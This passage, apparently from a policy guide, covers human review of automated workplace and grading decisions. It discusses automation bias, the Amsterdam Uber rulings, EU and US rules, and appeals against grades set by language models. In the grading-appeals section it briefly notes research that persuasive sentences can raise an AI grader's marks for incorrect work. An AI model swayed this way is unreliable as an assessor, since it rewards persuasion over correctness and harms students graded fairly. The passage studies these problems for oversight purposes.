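> Did any of these affect your work?
>
> - Faulty equipment or software
> - Other duties, such as training a colleague
> - Less working time than usual, for any reason
> - Something else
> - Nothing I know of
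> - I would rather not say
>
> If so, on which dates, and roughly how much working time did you lose? Please do not include medical details.
>
> Only Maria in HR will read your answer. Your manager will see the corrected figure but not the reason. If you do not reply, we will not assume that nothing affected your work.

The message gives the figure so that she can dispute it if it is wrong. The phrase "for any reason" lets her report a bad month without putting her health on record. If the lost time entitles her to legal protection or different equipment, Maria can explain how to request it separately. The employer may need more detail for that request.

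The promises in these messages have to be true. If her manager can open the HR folder, or Maria reports to him, the employer should fix that before sending anything. If an employee's private answer comes up in a pay meeting, she will probably tell her colleagues, and they will tick "Nothing I know of" the next time the company asks.

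## Human review and appeals that can change the result

Some people don't reply even to careful questions, and others learn only later that their scanner was faulty. When software has flagged or marked down someone who had a good explanation, a human reviewer is often the last person who can correct the result before it does harm.

### What a reviewer needs

A warehouse system proposes a warning for a picker with a 55-minute gap between scans, and a manager at head office has to approve it. The scans don't show why she stopped scanning, so the manager has to be able to check the fault log, call the floor supervisor and hear from the picker.

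A reviewer needs time to examine each warning issued to a picker. If his employer expects 30 decisions an hour, he will approve most warnings unread. He also needs the authority to cancel a warning without asking the person who wanted it. If he reports to the picker's boss, or his own appraisal suffers when he cancels too many warnings, he has formal permission to cancel them but is not free to use it.

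It also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the software's recommendation. The program can first show him the log and the picker's account, have him record "explained", "not explained" or "can't tell", and then show him the score and the proposed warning. He still knows that something led to the review, so the employer could mix in a few gaps that the system didn't flag.

### How often reviewers follow the software

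Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other available information contradicts it. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled studies of decision support software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise helped, but even this group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

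Radiologists can check AI advice against the image, but a manager with only a productivity score has nothing to check it against. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The low rate doesn't prove that staff deferred too much, since the software might have been right, but it would be surprising for such a crude sorting to be right 99% of the time.

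Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud from 2013 to 2015. The state later reviewed the fraud findings and found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated ones were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong too, so thousands of people were falsely accused despite human involvement. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between the error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

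Reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. The call workers didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

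Some evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Together, these methods reduced how often people followed bad advice, although people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Deciding first therefore makes reviewers more independent, which is an improvement only if they have some basis for their own view.

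### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies require people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which he argues they mostly can't do. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms that nobody could defend on their merits, and lets them blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

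Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before the public or its representatives approved an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Green's argument is convincing against rules that require only a human somewhere in the process. It is weaker against a reviewer who has information the algorithm lacks, as the child welfare study suggests, and Green writes about government, where a flawed algorithm can affect someone's liberty. But his demand for evidence also suits employers, who can meet it with fairly little effort. A company can test its review process on 40 old flags that a circumstance later turned out to explain and 40 that had no such explanation. If reviewers clear 35 of the first group and 5 of the second, the process works reasonably well. If they clear 4 and 3, the company should not tell staff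 that a human checks every warning.

### What free discretion costs

Giving reviewers more freedom can make decisions worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, and those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, their exceptions should have improved the results.

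Discretion can also favour some groups. Kentucky gave judges a risk score and recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail by default. Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants.

Human reviewers can also disagree with each other. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, had two people mark the same 30 answers to a programming question worth 15 points. One gave an average of 6.8 points and the other 9.0. When they marked the answers again later, the averages were 7.1 and 8.8. Each was fairly consistent, but a student's mark would have depended on which of them marked her paper.

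An employer can limit these problems without taking away the reviewer's power to change the result. The reviewer would have to record the fact that justifies the change, such as "conveyor stopped from 10:15 to 11:10, fault log", and a fixed rule would then determine the allowance. If the reason wasn't on a list of accepted reasons, a second person would have to agree. The reviewer could still find out what happened, but couldn't give larger allowances to people he likes. An auditor could also use the written reasons to check whether similar explanations get similar results.

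### Article 22 and the Amsterdam rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

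On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A central question was how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. In one case, Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software first detected suspicious patterns using dozens of rules, and two employees from Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they also had to consider other facts and circumstances. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team was in Kraków, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver before deciding whether to make a block permanent.

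Uber had interviewed one of the drivers before deactivating his account, and the court accepted that a human had really been involved. It saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the other three or let them give their side. The court overturned the lower court's view and found that the reviews in those three cases were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had therefore made the three decisions by software alone, in breach of Article 22.

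The court gave little weight to two reviewers and a written protocol when no one had spoken with the driver. Hearing the person was the most persuasive evidence that the review was real, and it is also the easiest way for a reviewer to learn about a circumstance the software missed. The ruling doesn't require companies to accept a driver's explanation, or even to hold an interview in every review.

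*Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, describes a case in which Ola argued that the court should consider whether the company had made decisions based on its fraud score. The court instead considered whether software alone had produced the score, because the score itself significantly affected drivers. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. Although that case was about credit, the same reasoning could apply to an employer whose managers routinely sign whatever rating the software suggests.

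The rulings also gave drivers a right to know the main factors behind such decisions and their weight. But Metikoš (2023) points out in the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court confined this right to decisions made solely by software, so the Uber driver who got an interview was refused the explanation. A company can therefore avoid having to explain its software by adding a human, even if the software did most of the assessment. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020.

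Winning in court changed little for most drivers. In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). *Data Laws at Work* reports that data requests by the non-profit organisation behind the cases got some drivers their jobs back. But Ola explained how it allocated rides only by listing factors, from cancellation history to fuel type, without giving their weights. The essay concludes that transparency isn't enough and that the law should forbid software to dismiss people or set their pay. In a newer collective claim, in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation already breach Article 22.

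### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (available on the law database EUR-Lex) goes further for the about 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for overriding it.

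The directive also comes closest to requiring someone to consider circumstances. A platform must give workers a contact person with whom they can discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons" behind a decision. The platform must also give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Written reasons would have helped the Meta employees who couldn't show how the company had selected them for layoffs, but the directive doesn't cover ordinary employers.

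If an app suspended a rider for missing shifts while she was in hospital, she could explain this to the contact person, and the platform would have to give her a substantiated reply. The directive requires the platform to correct the decision only if it infringed her rights, so whether the platform must lift the suspension depends on other laws on sickness and discrimination.

Most riders can't use these rights yet. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all the others missed the deadline. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed laws, and said about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. The fourth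 country appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with those three. Workers elsewhere generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until their country acts they have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that scores exams or manages workers as high-risk (European Commission, *AI Act*). The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated that month.

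Once the duties apply, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Employers and schools will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these duties expressly requires anyone to ask why a result was poor. The closest one requires organisations that control the input data to make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employee could argue that a record without her leave dates fails that test, but no court has had to decide this.

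Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. So an employer can't use webcam software to guess which employees are having a hard time, even to help them.

### US state rules

American states have taken several approaches, and most of their rules deal with notice or discrimination.

| Rule | Does it require a human? | Does anyone have to consider circumstances? |
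|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules on automated decisions, binding on businesses that already use them from 1 January 2027 | A business must usually let people opt out, or appeal to a human who can change the decision | Yes, on appeal: the reviewer must consider information the person submits |
| California warehouse quota law, in force since 2022 | No | Yes, a few: time spent complying with safety rules counts as productive, and quotas can't prevent legally required breaks |
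| Illinois law on AI in employment, in force since 1 January 2026 | No; employers must tell workers about the AI | Only where ignoring them has a discriminatory effect |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Yes, on appeal, if technically feasible | Not expressly, but people can correct wrong data |

California's privacy rules contain the best definition of a real reviewer. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a manager meets that standard, these rules no longer cover the decision, so adding a human can reduce a worker's rights, as in Amsterdam. Unlike in Amsterdam, though, the human has to consider more than the score. Colorado's legislature postponed its act from February to June 2026, and employers there should check the current text.

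Older laws often impose a clearer duty than AI rules do. US federal rules forbid employers to count leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act against someone in an attendance policy, whether a person or a program keeps the count. Disability law in the US and the EU requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. An employer that sends every flag to a well-trained human reviewer, but tells the reviewer to disregard whether an absence was protected leave, can comply with most AI rules and still break these older laws.

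### Appeals against AI-assigned grades

In autumn 2024, Aytutuldu and colleagues used language models to mark about 850 papers from eleven quizzes and exams in a programming course at a Turkish university. Students made 185 appeals through an online form, and 137 of them (74%) led to a changed grade. The average grade across all the appeals rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100, or about 17 points for each grade that changed. Some students complained that they had received no credit for partly correct answers.

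These figures suggest that many of the first marks were too harsh, but they don't show how many. Language models also decided the appeals, using the question, the rubric, the answer, the first evaluation and the student's objection. Hwang and colleagues found that persuasive sentences can raise a model's marks even for incorrect work. Some of the 137 changes may therefore have corrected mistakes, while others may have rewarded persuasive objections. Having people mark the same papers again without reading the objections would have helped to distinguish corrections from the effects of persuasion.

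The appeals also did little to improve students' opinion of the system. Of 49 students who answered a survey at the end of the course, 43 opposed using the system again, and none expressed confidence in its fairness.

An appeal limited to checking the mark against the answer can't help a student whose laptop froze during the exam. She needs to reach someone who can check the fault and offer another exam, and the notice that comes with her grade should include instructions for doing so.

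### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a company's system flags 1,000 people as underperforming, 80 of them appeal, and 60 win. The system's error rate is still unknown, because nobody has reviewed the other 920 flags. The share of appeals that succeeded, 75%, is probably higher than the error rate, since people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. The share of all flags that were overturned, 6%, may be too low, because some people with a strong case don't know they can appeal, fear their manager, or would have to reveal an illness to win.

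The same 75% reversal rate fits very different systems. If the company decided all 80 appeals correctly:

| Undeserved flags among the 920 | Undeserved flags in total | Share of these that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 106 | 57% |
| 25% | 290 | 21% |
| 70% | 704 | 9% |

To find out which row it is in, the company has to review a random sample of the 920. For each of 100 sampled people, the auditor checks leave records and fault logs and asks the person what happened, because rereading the score would only confirm it. If 25 of the 100 flags are undeserved, the best estimate is 230 among the 920, with a 95% margin of error from about 155 to 305. Adding the 60 successful appeals gives about 290 undeserved flags. If a sample of 400 found the same share, the range for the 920 would narrow to about 200 to 260, but at half an hour each the reviews would take 200 hours instead of 50.

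Some people won't answer the auditor either. If 25 of 100 audited flags were undeserved, 60 were deserved and 15 remain unknown, the auditor should report that between 25% and 40% were undeserved, before allowing for sampling error. Treating the 15 as deserved would repeat the mistake the auditor is looking for.

A sample chosen by software can't replace the random sample. Sapkota and Murshed propose a grading system in which a second program compares marks across students and sends inconsistent or unusual ones to the instructor. That would help catch marking mistakes, although their experiment didn't test it. But a model can mark a hundred unfinished scripts consistently, and if none of the marks looks unusual, the program won't send any of them to the instructor.

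When the audit finds an undeserved flag, the company should correct it and look for others with the same cause. If eight of the 25 came from one line with a faulty conveyor, the company should re-examine the case of everyone flagged on that line, including people who lost their appeals.

### Comparing flag rates

The company can also compare people who took leave with people who didn't. Bias audits often omit this comparison. New York City's rules on hiring and promotion software, for example, require comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity but not by disability or leave.

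Say the company has 10,000 employees, of whom 1,000 took leave during the year. The system flagged 20% of them and 8.9% of the others. Before blaming the software, the auditor should compare people in similar jobs, because the warehouse has both more flags and more leave:

| | Took leave | Flagged | No leave | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 | 182 (26%) | 3,300 | 594 (18%) |
| Office | 300 | 18 (6%) | 5,700 | 206 (3.6%) |
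| **Total** | **1,000** | **200 (20%)** | **9,000** | **800 (8.9%)** |

Comparing people who took leave with colleagues in the same part of the company explains only part of the gap. At their colleagues' rate, the system would have flagged about 137 of them instead of 200. To see whether it counted the leave itself against them, the auditor can remove the weeks of leave from the record and run the flagging rule again. If the 63 or so extra flags disappear, the company has found a fault it can fix. If they remain, the cause may be something the rule still misses, such as a slow return to work, and the auditor should investigate more of those cases individually.

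The same comparison for people with disability accommodations usually involves small numbers. If the system flags 9 of 60 such employees (15%) and 10% of everyone else, chance could easily explain the difference. It makes more sense to look into all nine cases, which could take a day or two, than to wait years for better statistics.

Whoever makes these comparisons needs to know who took leave or has an accommodation, but the scoring system and the managers shouldn't have that information. Someone in HR who already has the records can do the matching and report only the totals. If only one person on a team has an accommodation, HR should combine that team's results with those of other teams before reporting them, because the team's total would identify her.
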